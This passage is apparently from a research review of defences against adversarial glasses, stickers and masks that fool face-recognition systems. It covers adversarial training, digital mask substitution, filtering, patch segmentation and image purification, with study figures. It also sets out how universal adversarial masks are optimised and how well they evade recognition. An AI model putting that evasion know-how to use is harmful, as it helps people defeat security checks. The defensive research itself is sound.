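DOA did nothing to stop simulated dodging and almost nothing to stop dodging with printed glasses. It made impersonation much harder, although the result for printed glasses is less reliable than it looks. Three people wore the glasses, and the researchers photographed each of them ten times. Against the defended network, one wearer passed for the target in all ten photographs, another in one and the third in none. The researchers drew new targets at random for each network, so some of the improvement may come from less suitable pairings of wearer and target. An undefended version of the system with a gallery of 100 people also stopped one wearer completely. The simulated figures are much more reliable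 because they rest on ten rounds of up to 1,024 photographs each.

The difference between impersonation and dodging may arise because an impersonator has to bring the embedding close to one particular template, while a dodger can move it in any direction away from their own. DOA may limit how far a pattern can move the embedding, so that it often stops short of a chosen target but still ends up nearer to somebody else than to the wearer. The similarity scores fit this explanation. In simulated impersonation, the target's average lead over the wearer shrank from 0.34 to 0.09. In dodging, the closest wrong person still led by 0.36, down from 0.50.

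However, adversarial training does not always protect against accessories it was not trained on. In Yang and colleagues' test, white-box impersonation attacks on ArcFace still nearly always succeeded after DOA training, though the attack used in that training was weak.

The infrared result is also hard to reconcile with Li and Ji's test, in which DOA networks still recognised most people in simulated glasses. Both sets of glasses covered a smaller area than DOA's usual rectangle. But the tests used different types of image, and Li and Ji's network chose among ten people it had seen in training, while Cohen and Sharif's compared embeddings across a gallery of 361. Dodging also always succeeded against Cohen and Sharif's undefended versions with 10 and 100 people, but they applied DOA only to the version with the full gallery, so their experiment can't show how much the larger gallery contributed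 to the failure.

DOA helped somewhat against glasses computed on a different network. Cohen and Sharif computed simulated glasses on the original LightCNN, from which both the defended and the undefended network were derived. Dodging with these glasses succeeded 100% of the time on the undefended network and 69% of the time on the defended one. For impersonation, the success rates were 65% and 37%. With printed glasses, dodging rates differed little between the two networks (43% and 40%).

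The defence made the network more vulnerable to glasses computed on ResNeSt, a network of a quite different design. Simulated dodging succeeded 1% of the time on the undefended network and 20% of the time on the defended one. With printed glasses, dodging succeeded in none of the 30 photographs on the undefended network and in ten on the defended one. Cohen and Sharif don't explain the increase. Testing a retrained network only against white-box attacks could therefore miss a weakness that the retraining introduced.

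### People the network has never seen

Closed-set recognisers may be easier to defend because they train on the same people they later have to recognise. Face verification, which compares two photographs, also has to work for people who were not in the training data. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath developed a form of adversarial training for this task in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020).

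Two photographs of different people usually also differ in pose, expression and background, so a network trained on ordinary pairs can learn to tell them apart without relying much on the faces. It then has little information for recognising someone when a pattern covers the eyes. Arvinte and colleagues therefore used a generative network with a disentangled representation, which stores a person's identity separately from everything else in the photograph.

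Suppose that x is a photograph of Anna and t is a photograph of Ben. The generative network produces two more images. One, y, is Anna redrawn from her own photograph. The other, u, shows Anna's face with Ben's pose, expression and background. The recogniser F then learns by minimising

L = |F(x) − F(y)|² + max( m − |F(t) − F(u)|², 0 ).

The first term pulls the embeddings of the two images of Anna together. The second pushes the embedding of Ben's image away from that of the image of Anna in the same pose, until the squared distance between them reaches m, which the researchers set to 10. Because t and u share the same pose and background, the recogniser has to separate them by their faces.

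The adversarial part of the training places rectangles at random positions, covering 2% to 20% of the image. Ten rounds of PGD fill them with a pattern that makes Anna look less like herself to the recogniser (dodging) or Ben look more like Anna (impersonation).

Using random positions avoids DOA's search for the most harmful position. Training took about 11 hours, compared with 25 for DOA on the same hardware. But the generative network took another 14 hours, so the method saves time only if a developer already has such a network.

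The researchers tested white-box impersonation on 27 people who had not appeared in training. The attackers used glasses covering 2.6% of the image, a square patch of about the same area in the best position they could find, or a patch over the eyes covering about 10%, with one pattern for many wearers. The scores below give the probability that the system rates two photographs of the same person as more alike than an attacked pair showing two different people. Guessing would score 0.5.

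| Training method | No attack | Glasses | Square patch | Eye patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs, no adversarial training | 0.977 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Random rectangles, real photographs only | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| DOA | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
| Generated pairs and random rectangles | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

Training on rectangles clearly helped against glasses here, even for people who were not in the training data. The full method raised the score from 0.590 to 0.868 without lowering it on clean images. DOA's score was close enough that the small number of test subjects could explain the difference. Training with random rectangles worked much less well when the researchers used only real photographs, so a developer who wants to skip DOA's search seems to need the generated pairs.

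Arvinte and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. They let the attacker imitate the generated version of the target's photograph as well as the real one, in case the gradients between real photographs were misleading. The score for glasses fell only from 0.868 to 0.867. They also tried filling the glasses with random noise, and the most effective of 1,000 patterns lowered the score only from 0.978 to 0.973.

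These scores don't show how well the system would work at a real door. They average over all possible thresholds, including ones so loose that no operator would use them. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker using glasses could change about 100 pixels. None of the accessories was as large as a mask.

Dodging remained a serious weakness. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the new method withstood 25.2% of dodging attempts and DOA withstood 19.8%. About three quarters or more of the attempts therefore succeeded, much as in the infrared study.

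Adversarial training can also make open-set systems less accurate on clean images. *RobFR* includes six recognisers trained against faint changes to the whole image. They classified 85.0% to 91.3% of clean pairs correctly on a standard set of photographs, compared with 99.4% to 99.6% for ordinary recognisers with simple input filters. Arvinte and colleagues found no such loss, perhaps because training on small rectangles leaves most of the face intact, but their test was much smaller.

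The *RobFR* results also show how quickly protection can weaken when the attack changes. The developers trained these networks against attacks that could alter each colour value by up to 8 brightness steps. Under attacks with the same kind of limit, the smallest change that allowed dodging was typically 9.9 steps for an adversarially trained ArcFace network, compared with 1.7 for an ordinary one. *RobFR* also tested attacks that limited the overall size of the change instead, which lets an attacker alter some pixels more than others. By that measure, the smallest successful change was 2.2 for the adversarially trained network and 0.9 for the ordinary one, so the advantage shrank from nearly sixfold to about two and a half times. Both attacks made faint changes to the whole image, so a mask differs from the training attack much more than the second attack did.

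### Training on adversarial masks

If training on rectangles doesn't protect against masks, developers could train on masks instead. In 2021, Zolfi and colleagues proposed adding photographs of people in adversarial masks to the training data, with both universal and tailor-made patterns. But they tested only their other proposal, which is to replace the worn mask digitally.

No later study appears to have run the test either. The closest recent work on open-set systems seems to be Yang and colleagues' 2025 test of DOA on ArcFace, which used patches covering only 8% of the image.

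There are some reasons to expect the proposal to work. Kilany and Mahfouz note that training on a newly discovered kind of attack can help against that kind. Effective masks also seem to have a lot in common. When Zolfi and colleagues computed one mask from photographs of women and another from photographs of men, each worked nearly as well on the other group, and even the mask computed from women resembled a male face. A network might learn to ignore such shared features from fairly few examples. If FaceNet's result holds up, a network can withstand most masks without having trained on any.

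But effective masks don't all look alike. The masks that Zolfi and colleagues computed on the recognisers ArcFace and CosFace had similar colours, while the one they computed on MagFace had completely different colours. A network trained on masks from one recogniser might therefore remain vulnerable to masks from another.

A more serious risk is that the network memorises the masks in its training data. An attacker could then compute a new mask against the retrained network. To prevent this, developers would probably have to compute new masks for every batch, as they do with other patterns in standard adversarial training. This would take a lot of computation for tailor-made masks, which have to be computed separately for each person. Universal masks need fewer separate computations, but each mask has to work on many faces. Zolfi and colleagues don't say whether they would recompute the masks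 during training.

The training might also affect people without masks. Zolfi and colleagues' images are 112 by 112 pixels, and the pattern is 60 by 112 before the software fits it to the face, which is more than half the image. A network often trained on misleading patterns there may learn to ignore the lower face altogether. That would make an adversarial mask about as harmless as a plain one. But the network would also lose information needed to tell bare faces apart, so developers would have to include enough ordinary photographs in the training to preserve it.

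A convincing test would compute new masks against the retrained network, use people absent from the training data and fix the false acceptance rate. It would also compare the network with one trained on the same number of plain masks, because any improvement might come only from better recognition of partly covered faces.

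## How much recognition does digitally replacing a worn mask restore?

Besides training on adversarial masks, Zolfi and colleagues proposed mask substitution, a defence that changes the photograph, not the recogniser. Software draws a plain blue mask over whatever mask the person is wearing, so the adversarial pattern never reaches the recogniser. In videos of people walking down a corridor, this raised the recognition rate from 5.72% to 57.3%, slightly above the rate for people who wore real blue masks. But the researchers gave the defence only one paragraph and tested it against a single kind of attack.

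### The universal mask

The attack is one printed pattern that should stop a recogniser from identifying anyone who wears it. To compute it, Zolfi and colleagues used 500 photographs of 100 people, half of them women, and started from a plain white mask. In each round, software drew the mask onto a batch of faces and the recogniser turned the masked faces into embeddings. An optimiser then adjusted the mask's colours to make these embeddings less similar to the wearers' templates:

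minimise over p: E[ (1 + cos( f(R(p, x)), e )) / 2 ] + 0.1 · V(p).

Here p is the pattern, x a photograph, R the drawing software, f the recogniser and e the template of the person in the photograph. The fraction rescales the cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1. E is the average over the photographs and over small random changes in the mask's position, brightness and contrast. These changes are meant to make the pattern work even when the mask sits slightly crooked or the corridor is badly lit. V(p) measures how abruptly colours change between neighbouring pixels, so keeping it low produces a smooth pattern.

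On digital photographs of 200 other people, the finished mask lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1. Masks computed separately for each wearer lowered it only about 0.1 further. The attacker also doesn't need to know the exact recogniser, since a mask computed on a 100-layer version of ArcFace lowered the similarity to between 0.17 and 0.18 on the 34-layer and 50-layer versions, and to 0.28 on the 18-layer version.

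### Drawing one mask over another

To replace a mask convincingly, the software has to work out how a mask would sit on a face that may be turned or tilted. Zolfi and colleagues had already solved this problem for the attack, and they reused their drawing software for the defence. It works roughly as follows:

1. Find the landmarks of the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the line of the jaw.
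2. Use the landmarks to decide which part of the face each pixel of the standard blue mask should cover.
3. Reconstruct the face in 3D. A neural network estimates the depth of each point from the single photograph.
4. Unfold the face and the blue mask into a shared flat layout, called UV space, in which the tip of the nose always has the same position, whichever way the head is turned.
5. Lay the blue mask over the face in this layout and convert the result back into an ordinary photograph.
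6. Compute the embedding and compare it with the templates as usual.

The software puts the blue mask where a mask normally sits, without detecting the edge of the worn mask, so a worn mask that is larger or sits higher could leave a strip of the adversarial pattern visible. This is very unlikely in a digital test, because the same software draws both masks. The corridor videos are therefore better evidence that substitution works.

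A larger blue mask would cover more of any stray pattern, but it would also hide more of the face. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) measured how this affects recognition in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They drew plain masks onto border-crossing photographs and compared these with the same travellers' application photographs. For the median algorithm submitted after mid-March 2020, misses were about 6 times as common with a mask below the nose as with a bare face, about 20 times as common with a mask at the usual height, and about 30 times as common with one that reached almost to the eyes. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many misses as rounder ones. An operator should therefore make the drawn mask only as large as needed to cover the masks people actually wear.

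The colour of the drawn mask may matter too. Many of the algorithms made more errors with black and red masks than with light blue and white ones, but Ngan and colleagues did not establish why. Light blue is a sensible default, though it helps to test a few colours on the recogniser in use.

### The corridor test

Zolfi and colleagues built a surveillance system from a network camera, a face detector and the 100-layer ArcFace recogniser they had used to compute the adversarial pattern. The camera recorded 15 men and 15 women, who each walked along a long corridor seven times. They walked once with a bare face, once in a disposable blue mask and once in a mask of randomly coloured pixels. On two more walks they wore masks printed with the lower half of a face, one a man's and one a woman's, because the adversarial pattern resembles a face. On the other two they wore the adversarial pattern,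 printed once on paper and once on fabric.

The system declared a match when the cosine similarity exceeded 0.38. The researchers chose this threshold by drawing various masks onto photographs of 1,000 people and finding the value at which 1% of comparisons between different people would wrongly count as matches. They considered this error rate suitable for a camera in a semi-critical setting. It is quite a loose standard, since a stranger would match at least one of 30 templates in about 26% of frames if the comparisons were independent (1 − 0.99³⁰). To reduce false alarms, the system counted a person as identified only after recognising them in seven frames out of ten.

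| Worn in the corridor | Recognition rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Disposable blue mask | 53.04% |
| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.61% |
| Adversarial mask with a blue mask drawn over it | 57.3% |

The random colours reduced recognition no more than the plain blue mask, so a busy pattern alone doesn't explain the attack's success. The printed faces reduced it considerably even though they weren't optimised against the recogniser, perhaps because the system treated the printed mouth and chin as the wearer's own. Digital replacement should also help honest people wearing such novelty masks, but Zolfi and colleagues tested it only on adversarial masks.

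Wang and colleagues' 2022 survey of physical attacks swaps the figures for fabric and paper. The original order is probably right, because Zolfi and colleagues attribute the difference to the printer's trouble reproducing exact colours on fabric, which would make the fabric mask less effective. Their substitution result starts from 5.72%, so it presumably comes from the videos of the fabric mask.

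### How much recognition came back

Zolfi and colleagues first tried substitution on about 10,000 digital images of 100 people. The system recognised the right person in 0.4% of the images with the adversarial mask drawn on, and in 65.5% after the software drew a blue mask over it. They then did the same with faces cut from the corridor videos, and the rate rose from 5.72% to 57.3%.

In the corridor, the adversarial mask lowered the recognition rate by 69 percentage points compared with a bare face, and digital replacement restored nearly 52 of those points, or about three quarters. Most of the remaining loss comes from the hidden lower face, which replacement can't recover. A real blue mask also lowered the rate by 22 points, so a rate in the fifties is about the most one could expect from this recogniser in this corridor.

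Zolfi and colleagues do not report a recognition rate for the same images with bare faces or with a plain mask alone, so the digital result of 65.5% could be close to the highest achievable rate or well below it.

The corridor result is 4 points above the rate for real blue masks, which is odd because the method can at best turn an adversarial mask into a plain one. The templates are a likely explanation. The researchers made each participant's template from two photographs and from copies of both with a standard mask drawn on. A blue mask drawn onto a video frame looks much like the one in the template, whereas a real mask has folds and shadows and fits each face differently. This explanation is an inference, since Zolfi and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

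Some of the gap could also be chance, because the participants walked separately for each mask and the results for the blue and the randomly coloured mask also differ by nearly 2 points. The detector may also have missed more of the difficult frames when people wore the adversarial mask, and missed frames don't count towards the rate. Drawing the blue mask over the real blue masks in the existing videos would test the template explanation. If the rate rose from 53% to about 57%, the drawn mask's resemblance to the template would probably be the cause.

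### Templates that include a mask

Zolfi and colleagues used masked templates because ordinary ones worked poorly with masks of any kind. They had compared two ways of making a template from five photographs of a person. One averages the embeddings of the photographs as they are. The other also includes a copy of each photograph with a blue, black or white mask drawn on. These are the average similarities for 100 people:

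| Template made from | Bare face | Blue mask | Black mask | White mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare photographs | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.407 | 0.428 |
| Bare photographs and masked copies | 0.682 | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.561 |

Including the masked copies raised the score for a blue mask by 0.148 and lowered the score for a bare face by only 0.050. The geometry of averaging explains why the exchange is so favourable. Suppose that u is Anna's bare-faced embedding and m her masked one, both of the same length. The similarity of a new photograph x to their average is

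cos( x, (u + m)/2 ) = (a + b) / √(2 + 2c),

where a is the similarity of x to u, b its similarity to m, and c the similarity of u and m to each other. Let c be 0.55. A new photograph of Anna in a blue mask might score 0.40 against u and 0.56 against m, which gives 0.96/1.76, or 0.55. A bare-faced photograph might score 0.73 and 0.47, which gives 0.68. Only the 0.40 and the 0.73 come from the study, and the other values are invented to fit its results. The average lies between the two embeddings and is fairly close to both, so Anna gets a usable score with or without a mask.

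The substitution defence turns every adversarial mask into a drawn blue one. With bare templates, such an image would score about 0.40 on average, barely above the 0.38 threshold the researchers used in the corridor. Their results therefore probably depend on the masked templates as well as the drawing, though they didn't test substitution without masked templates. An operator can easily add masked copies, since the software needs only the photographs already on file.

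The masked templates also gave the defence a small advantage, because Zolfi and colleagues computed the adversarial pattern against bare templates. The attacker therefore knew the recogniser but not the templates that the corridor system would use. An attacker who computed the pattern against the masked templates might do slightly better, although the existing pattern already prevented most recognition.

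Masked templates may also make strangers look more alike. Ngan and colleagues found that masks slightly reduced false matches for most algorithms when only the new image showed a mask. When the stored image showed one too, false matches at the same threshold were usually 10 to 100 times as common, though algorithms from at least two companies, Idemia and Pensees, kept the rate about constant. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, a summary for the general public, gives the example of a phone, which a stranger could unlock far more easily if the owner had worn a mask in the saved picture.

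The increase was probably smaller in Zolfi and colleagues' system. Their templates blend bare and masked images, and they set the threshold using faces with drawn masks, so the threshold already allows for some of the effect. But they used several kinds of mask for this, while substitution gives everyone the same blue one. They don't report how often the system accepted the wrong person after substitution, so some of the 4 points by which substitution outperformed the real blue mask could have come from higher scores for everybody, which would be no better than lowering the threshold. To find out, they would need to run substitution on photographs of different people and recompute the threshold from those.

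### From frames to people

A surveillance camera has many chances to recognise someone who walks past, so a rate of 57.3% may still be high enough for a useful security system. If each frame has a 53% chance of a match, as with the real blue mask, and the frames are independent, a run of ten frames would contain at least seven matches about 23% of the time. A system that requires seven matches in a run would then have a 92% chance of identifying the person at least once in ten separate runs, which together last only a few seconds on most cameras.

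Real frames are correlated, since someone close to the camera and facing it will match many times in a row. For the fabric adversarial mask, a calculation that assumes independent frames gives about one identification in five million runs, but the system identified one of the 30 participants. Matches evidently cluster in certain people or moments, so identification is easier than one would expect from the average match rate.

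None of the other masks concealed more than five of the 30 participants, so the system identified at least 25 (83%) with each mask. This includes the masks with printed faces, even though the system recognised their wearers in only 28% to 31% of frames. The fabric adversarial mask concealed 29 participants.

Zolfi and colleagues don't report how many people the system identified after substitution. At least 25 were identifiable when the recognition rate was half as high, so the number after substitution was probably at least 25 too, unless nearly all the recovered frames came from a few participants. With only 30 participants, a count of 25 would be compatible with a true rate of about 66% to 93%. A turnstile that takes a single picture would still turn away someone in an adversarial mask more than four times in ten, and an honest visitor in a plain mask about as often.

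### Attacks that the test left out

The substitution test covers dodging with a universal mask. Zolfi and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it, or against masks made for one person, although they had computed such masks for their digital experiments. They also did not test it on glasses, which a drawn mask would leave in place. They report no processing times, and the 3D reconstruction adds computation for every masked face in every frame. The system has to recognise that a face is masked before it can replace the mask, and they do not report how often that step would fail.

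Another important omission is impersonation, which attackers can also attempt with adversarial masks. In *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization*, Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023) used Zolfi and colleagues' method as a baseline for their own new attack. They computed masks meant to make the wearer pass for a particular public figure and tested them on a 50-layer ArcFace recogniser. In digital images, the masks succeeded 98.6% of the time for one target and 81.7% for another, while masks with random colours succeeded 0.3% and 2.7% of the time.

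The new masks that Gong and colleagues designed succeeded about as often, at 98.8% and 85.3%, and looked much more like ordinary patterned masks, so a guard would be less likely to notice them. Their appearance shouldn't affect substitution, which paints over a mask whether or not it looks suspicious.

Digitally replacing the worn mask with a blue one would presumably stop most impersonation, because it removes the adversarial pattern. The missing false acceptance rate then matters more, because giving everyone the same blue mask could bring their embeddings closer together. If it does, an impersonator who already looks somewhat like the target might still be accepted.

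No later study appears to have repeated the substitution test. Gong and colleagues reproduced part of the attack, which makes the threat more credible, but the recovery rates still come from a single research group, which tested 30 participants and used one recogniser in the corridor.

### How well recognisers handle plain masks now

If substitution turns an adversarial mask into a plain one, the benefit depends on how well the recogniser identifies people in plain masks. Zolfi and colleagues used recognisers that were not designed for masked faces, and developers have since made considerable progress in recognising such faces.

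In NIST's 2020 test, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the best algorithms failed to match 0.3% to 0.5% of people with bare faces and 2.4% to 5% of people in masks. Many other algorithms that did well on bare faces missed 10% to 40% of masked ones. By December 2023, the lowest miss rates had fallen to 0.13% for bare faces and 0.60% for masked ones, at a stricter false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. These later figures come from *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page where Neurotechnology promotes its third place in the NIST test, but the best results listed belong to competitors.

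Recent academic tests show a larger loss. In *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones*, which corrects their 2025 results, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared recognisers for use at airport security checks. They tested 100,000 pairs of bare faces and 100,000 pairs with masks, at a fixed false acceptance rate of 0.01%. In *LVFace*, You, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a new recogniser on a public benchmark with 12 types of mask, both real and drawn. In *MGFace*, Che, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used images with drawn masks to search for 1,659 people in a collection of bare-faced photographs.

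| Test and recogniser | Bare face | Plain mask |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, general 100-layer network | 99.11% | 80.93% |
| Same design, trained with some masked faces | 99.06% | 90.07% |
| You and colleagues, LVFace | 98.49% | 93.56% |
| Che and colleagues, FaceNet | 95.62% | 59.47% |
| FaceNet with extra matching of the upper face | 95.61% | 70.24% |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but rows can be compared within the two pairs that use the same basic network. Zhang and colleagues halved the loss from masks by including masked faces in 15% of the training data, with almost no decline in performance on bare faces. A smaller, 50-layer network gained even more, rising from 72.57% to 84.80%. An operator who digitally replaces masks could therefore probably recover more by also switching to a recogniser trained on masked faces, though nobody seems to have tested the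 combination.

Masks reduce accuracy more when the system searches a larger collection of faces. In a search among 10,000 people, Zhang and colleagues' best 100-layer network for masked faces ranked the right person first 98.15% of the time with bare faces and 89.60% with masks. Among 100,000 people, the figures were 96.05% and 80.22%. Digitally replacing the mask would leave the same gap between bare and masked faces, so it should work better at a company door than on a camera that compares passers-by with a long watch list.

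None of these figures predicts the result in a corridor like the one Zolfi and colleagues used. NIST's photographs mostly show people looking at the camera, and all its masks were drawn digitally in a single colour. In the corridor, the system recognised even bare faces in only 75% of frames. NIST advises operators to test their own software with real masks.

The extra matching step in Che and colleagues' system might offer another way to increase the accuracy that digital replacement can restore. The system first picks the 100 most similar people using the whole face. If the new image shows a mask, it then reorders these candidates by comparing only the upper part of the face. An adversarial mask would probably still cause errors, because it could distort the whole-face embedding so much that the right person was left out of the 100. Drawing a blue mask over the pattern beforehand might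 prevent that, and the upper-face comparison could then recover some of the accuracy lost to a plain mask.

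## Can the accessory be filtered out or removed instead?

Mask substitution works only for masks, so glasses and stickers need a defence that weakens or removes the adversarial pattern wherever it appears. These defences range from mild image filters to neural networks that repaint part of the face. Stronger changes remove more of the pattern but can also remove or falsify the features that identify the wearer.

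### Filtering the photograph

JPEG compression is the simplest option. It makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail that people barely notice. Faint adversarial changes consist largely of such detail, so heavy compression can remove much of their effect. The pattern on a pair of adversarial glasses is much bolder, so more of it survives.

Local gradients smoothing finds the areas of a photograph where abrupt changes in brightness cluster and evens them out, with little effect on the rest. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) explains that adversarial patches pack many such changes into a small area. A gradient here is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the gradient of the error that attackers use. The original comparison with JPEG and other filters used ImageNet photographs of objects, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025).

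*RADAP* tests both filters on faces, using a closed-set system with 100 people and simulated accessories. The attackers didn't account for the filters, and their patterns could change each colour value by at most 30% of its range. Without a defence, the system recognised nobody in adversarial glasses or masks. JPEG compression raised the recognition rate to 30% for glasses but only 0.02% for masks. Smoothing raised it to 47% for glasses and 13% for masks. With either filter, the system still recognised about 88% of people who wore nothing adversarial.

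On open-set systems, results varied widely by network. At a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, four networks with smoothing matched between 29% and 74% of people in adversarial glasses, while a fifth matched 97%. With JPEG compression, the fifth network matched 91%. *RADAP* gives no undefended rates for these systems, so the attack may have been weak there.

Filters can also make face recognition less accurate, even when the photograph contains an attack. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, tested several defences on FaceNet with face photographs that the undefended network always recognised. JPEG compression cut accuracy on these to 44%. On photographs with adversarial patches, it cut accuracy from 56% to 17%. Wei and colleagues suggest that face recognition relies on small local features, which a filter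 over the whole image disrupts. The loss was much smaller in the *RADAP* test, perhaps because the compression was lighter or the network tolerated it better.

In their smoothing test, the network recognised 72% of the faces with patches but only 61% of the unaltered ones. Smoothing should not make an attacked face easier to recognise than the same face without an attack, so the 72% is weak evidence that smoothing helps.

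### Hiding the most influential regions

Saliency masking looks for the parts of the image that most influence the recogniser's answer. Hayes proposed it in 2018 for adversarial patches in general. It works as follows:

1. Trace the network's answer back to the image to measure how strongly each pixel supported it.
2. Mark the pixels with the greatest influence.
3. Join marked pixels that lie close together into solid regions.
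4. Drop the small regions, which are more likely to belong to the face than to the attack.
5. Blank out the regions that remain and run the recogniser again.

Pauthner's 2019 bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evaluating defense strategies for facial recognition systems*, applied this method to the glasses that Sharif and colleagues introduced in 2016. *Robustifying Machine Perception for Image Recognition Systems*, an article from the German IT company inovex, gives fuller figures for what appear to be the same experiments. The recogniser distinguished 30 celebrities. The impersonation attacks were digital because printing distorted the colours so much that the printed glasses mostly failed.

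Saliency masking cut the impersonation success rate from 85.0% to 21.7% and raised the share of attacked photographs identified correctly from 13.3% to 60.0%. When the system also required a confidence of at least 0.8, impersonation success fell to 16.6%, but the share identified correctly fell by 6.7 percentage points.

These percentages are consistent with a test on 60 attacked photographs, which would give the 21.7% a margin of error of about ten points. The settings were also chosen because they worked best against this attack, and the article doesn't mention a separate set of attacks for the final test. A new set of glasses might defeat the same settings more often.

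In the successful examples, the software blanked only a small part of the frames. That may be enough because the attack relies on small effects adding up, and removing the most influential pixels disrupts that sum.

On faces, however, a region's strong influence on the decision is an ambiguous sign of an attack. Recognisers often rely, with good reason, on the area around the eyes, which is also where adversarial glasses sit. The region that dominates the decision could therefore be a printed frame or a distinctive pair of eyes. In the Munich test, masking lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 98.2% to 93.3%, or about 490 more errors per 10,000 photographs.

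Wei and colleagues found a far greater loss of accuracy on unaltered faces. With saliency masking, FaceNet recognised only 37% of them, although two other networks still classified 87% to 88% of unaltered object photographs correctly. The Munich settings probably did less damage because the search for them selected for accuracy on clean photographs as well as resistance to the attack.

Ordinary glasses make the ambiguity worse. A network can learn to associate frames with a particular person, as the smaller network in the 2016 study seems to have done with one glasses wearer. Such a person's frames influence recognition without being adversarial, and blanking them removes a feature that the recogniser uses to identify the wearer.

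### Finding the item and blanking it

A segmentation network can detect an adversarial patch from the appearance of its pixels. Developers train it on images with adversarial patches until it can label each pixel as part of a patch or part of the scene. The software then blanks the patch pixels before the recogniser sees the image.

The labels are rarely perfect, and a leftover strip of the pattern may still mislead the recogniser. *Segment and Complete* (2021), a defence for object-detection software, therefore adds a second step that fills out the labelled area to a full patch shape. This step provably covers the entire patch if the number of wrongly labelled pixels is below a certain limit.

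On faces, the method works well for compact items and badly for glasses. With it, the system in *RADAP*'s closed-set test recognised 91% of people in adversarial stickers and 79% in masks, but only 31% in glasses. On the five open-set networks, the rate for glasses was 0% to 6.5%. *RADAP* attributes such failures to complex patch shapes. Frames form a thin outline around two holes, which is hard to complete from a few correctly labelled pixels. *RADAP*'s own segmentation network is trained on irregular shapes and handles them much better.

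Even when segmentation is perfect, removing the accessory leaves part of the face missing. *RADAP* measures how much this affects recognition by blanking exactly the pixels that the attacker changed. The table shows the recognition rates for three versions of the same closed-set network, two of which were trained on photographs with parts cut out.

| Training of the recogniser | No attack | Glasses blanked | Stickers blanked | Mask blanked |
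|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 89.4% | 64.2% | 83.0% | 62.0% |
| Rectangles cut out at random | 93.0% | 88.7% | 90.8% | 83.1% |
| Irregular shapes cut out at random | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 87.5% |

The ordinary network lost 25 percentage points when the glasses were blanked, but the network trained on images with rectangles cut out lost only about 4. Much of the loss in the first row therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with holes, which training on cut-out images can fix without any adversarial patterns. An operator who plans to blank accessories should also retrain the recogniser.

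The glasses column also indicates that if the software blanked someone's ordinary frames by mistake, a suitably trained recogniser would usually still recognise the wearer. Such mistakes seem to have been rare in this test, since the network trained on cut-out rectangles recognised 92.97% of people in unaltered photographs both with and without Segment and Complete. But *RADAP* gives no separate result for people in glasses, who may have been a small minority.

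### Redrawing the whole face

Software can draw a new face instead of leaving a hole. In *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition* (2020), Zhou, Liang and Chen proposed redrawing the entire photograph. They assume that natural face photographs make up a small, connected part of all possible images, called a manifold, and that an attack pushes a photograph away from the manifold's most likely regions. The defence replaces the photograph with a similar one from those regions.

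The software first shrinks the photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of a faint adversarial change. A generative network then draws 1,000 versions of the face at 128 by 128 pixels, each with different random details. The software compares each version with the original photograph pixel by pixel and passes the closest one to the recogniser.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person. Faint changes of up to 8 brightness steps, computed with PGD, made the undefended system misjudge almost every pair. With the defence, the system correctly judged 69.7% of the same-person pairs and 96.0% of the different-person pairs. When the attackers also took the defence into account, the figures fell to 55.7% and 59.4%.

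But the defence also made the system reject more honest users. It failed to match 7.3% of unaltered same-person pairs, up from 0.8%. This isn't surprising, since the small image has only a sixteenth as many pixels as the new one, so the network has to make up most of the fine detail. When Zhou and colleagues varied only the random input, the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth changed so much that the results looked like different people.

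Keeping more of the original photograph would preserve more of the person's appearance, but also more of the attack. Versions of the network that received larger images did better on unaltered faces but were less robust. With an input of 16 by 16 pixels, the network seemed to generate an arbitrary face regardless of the photograph.

These tests used faint changes, not accessories. Adversarial glasses would probably survive the process fairly well, because frames take up the same share of a small picture as of a large one. Choosing the version closest to the original would also favour faces with similarly coloured frames.

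### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion purification also redraws the photograph, but it adds noise first. It then uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noisy pictures back into natural-looking ones. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, still describe the defences for image models as DiffPure and its follow-ups.

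The noisy photograph is

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

where x is the original, ε is random noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 (no noise) towards 0 (pure noise). The model then removes the noise step by step. If the noise has drowned out the adversarial change, the model has no trace of it to restore.

Suppose the noise typically shifts each colour value by 40 brightness steps, relative to the remaining photograph. A faint change of 8 steps is a fifth as large and disappears in the noise. A glasses pattern that differs from the skin by 120 steps is three times as large as the noise and stays clearly visible, so the model restores it along with the rest of the scene. To hide the pattern as thoroughly as the faint change, the noise would have to reach 600 steps, more than twice the full brightness range. That much noise would also erase the eyes and eyebrows, which stand out from the skin no more than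 the pattern does.

Wei and colleagues saw this happen with patches on object photographs. At noise levels of 0.15 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch remained, and at 0.7 and 0.9 the picture lost its overall structure. With DiffPure, one network classified 10.5% of images correctly under one attack that took the defence into account and 15.2% under another. It also misclassified about a third of the unaltered images.

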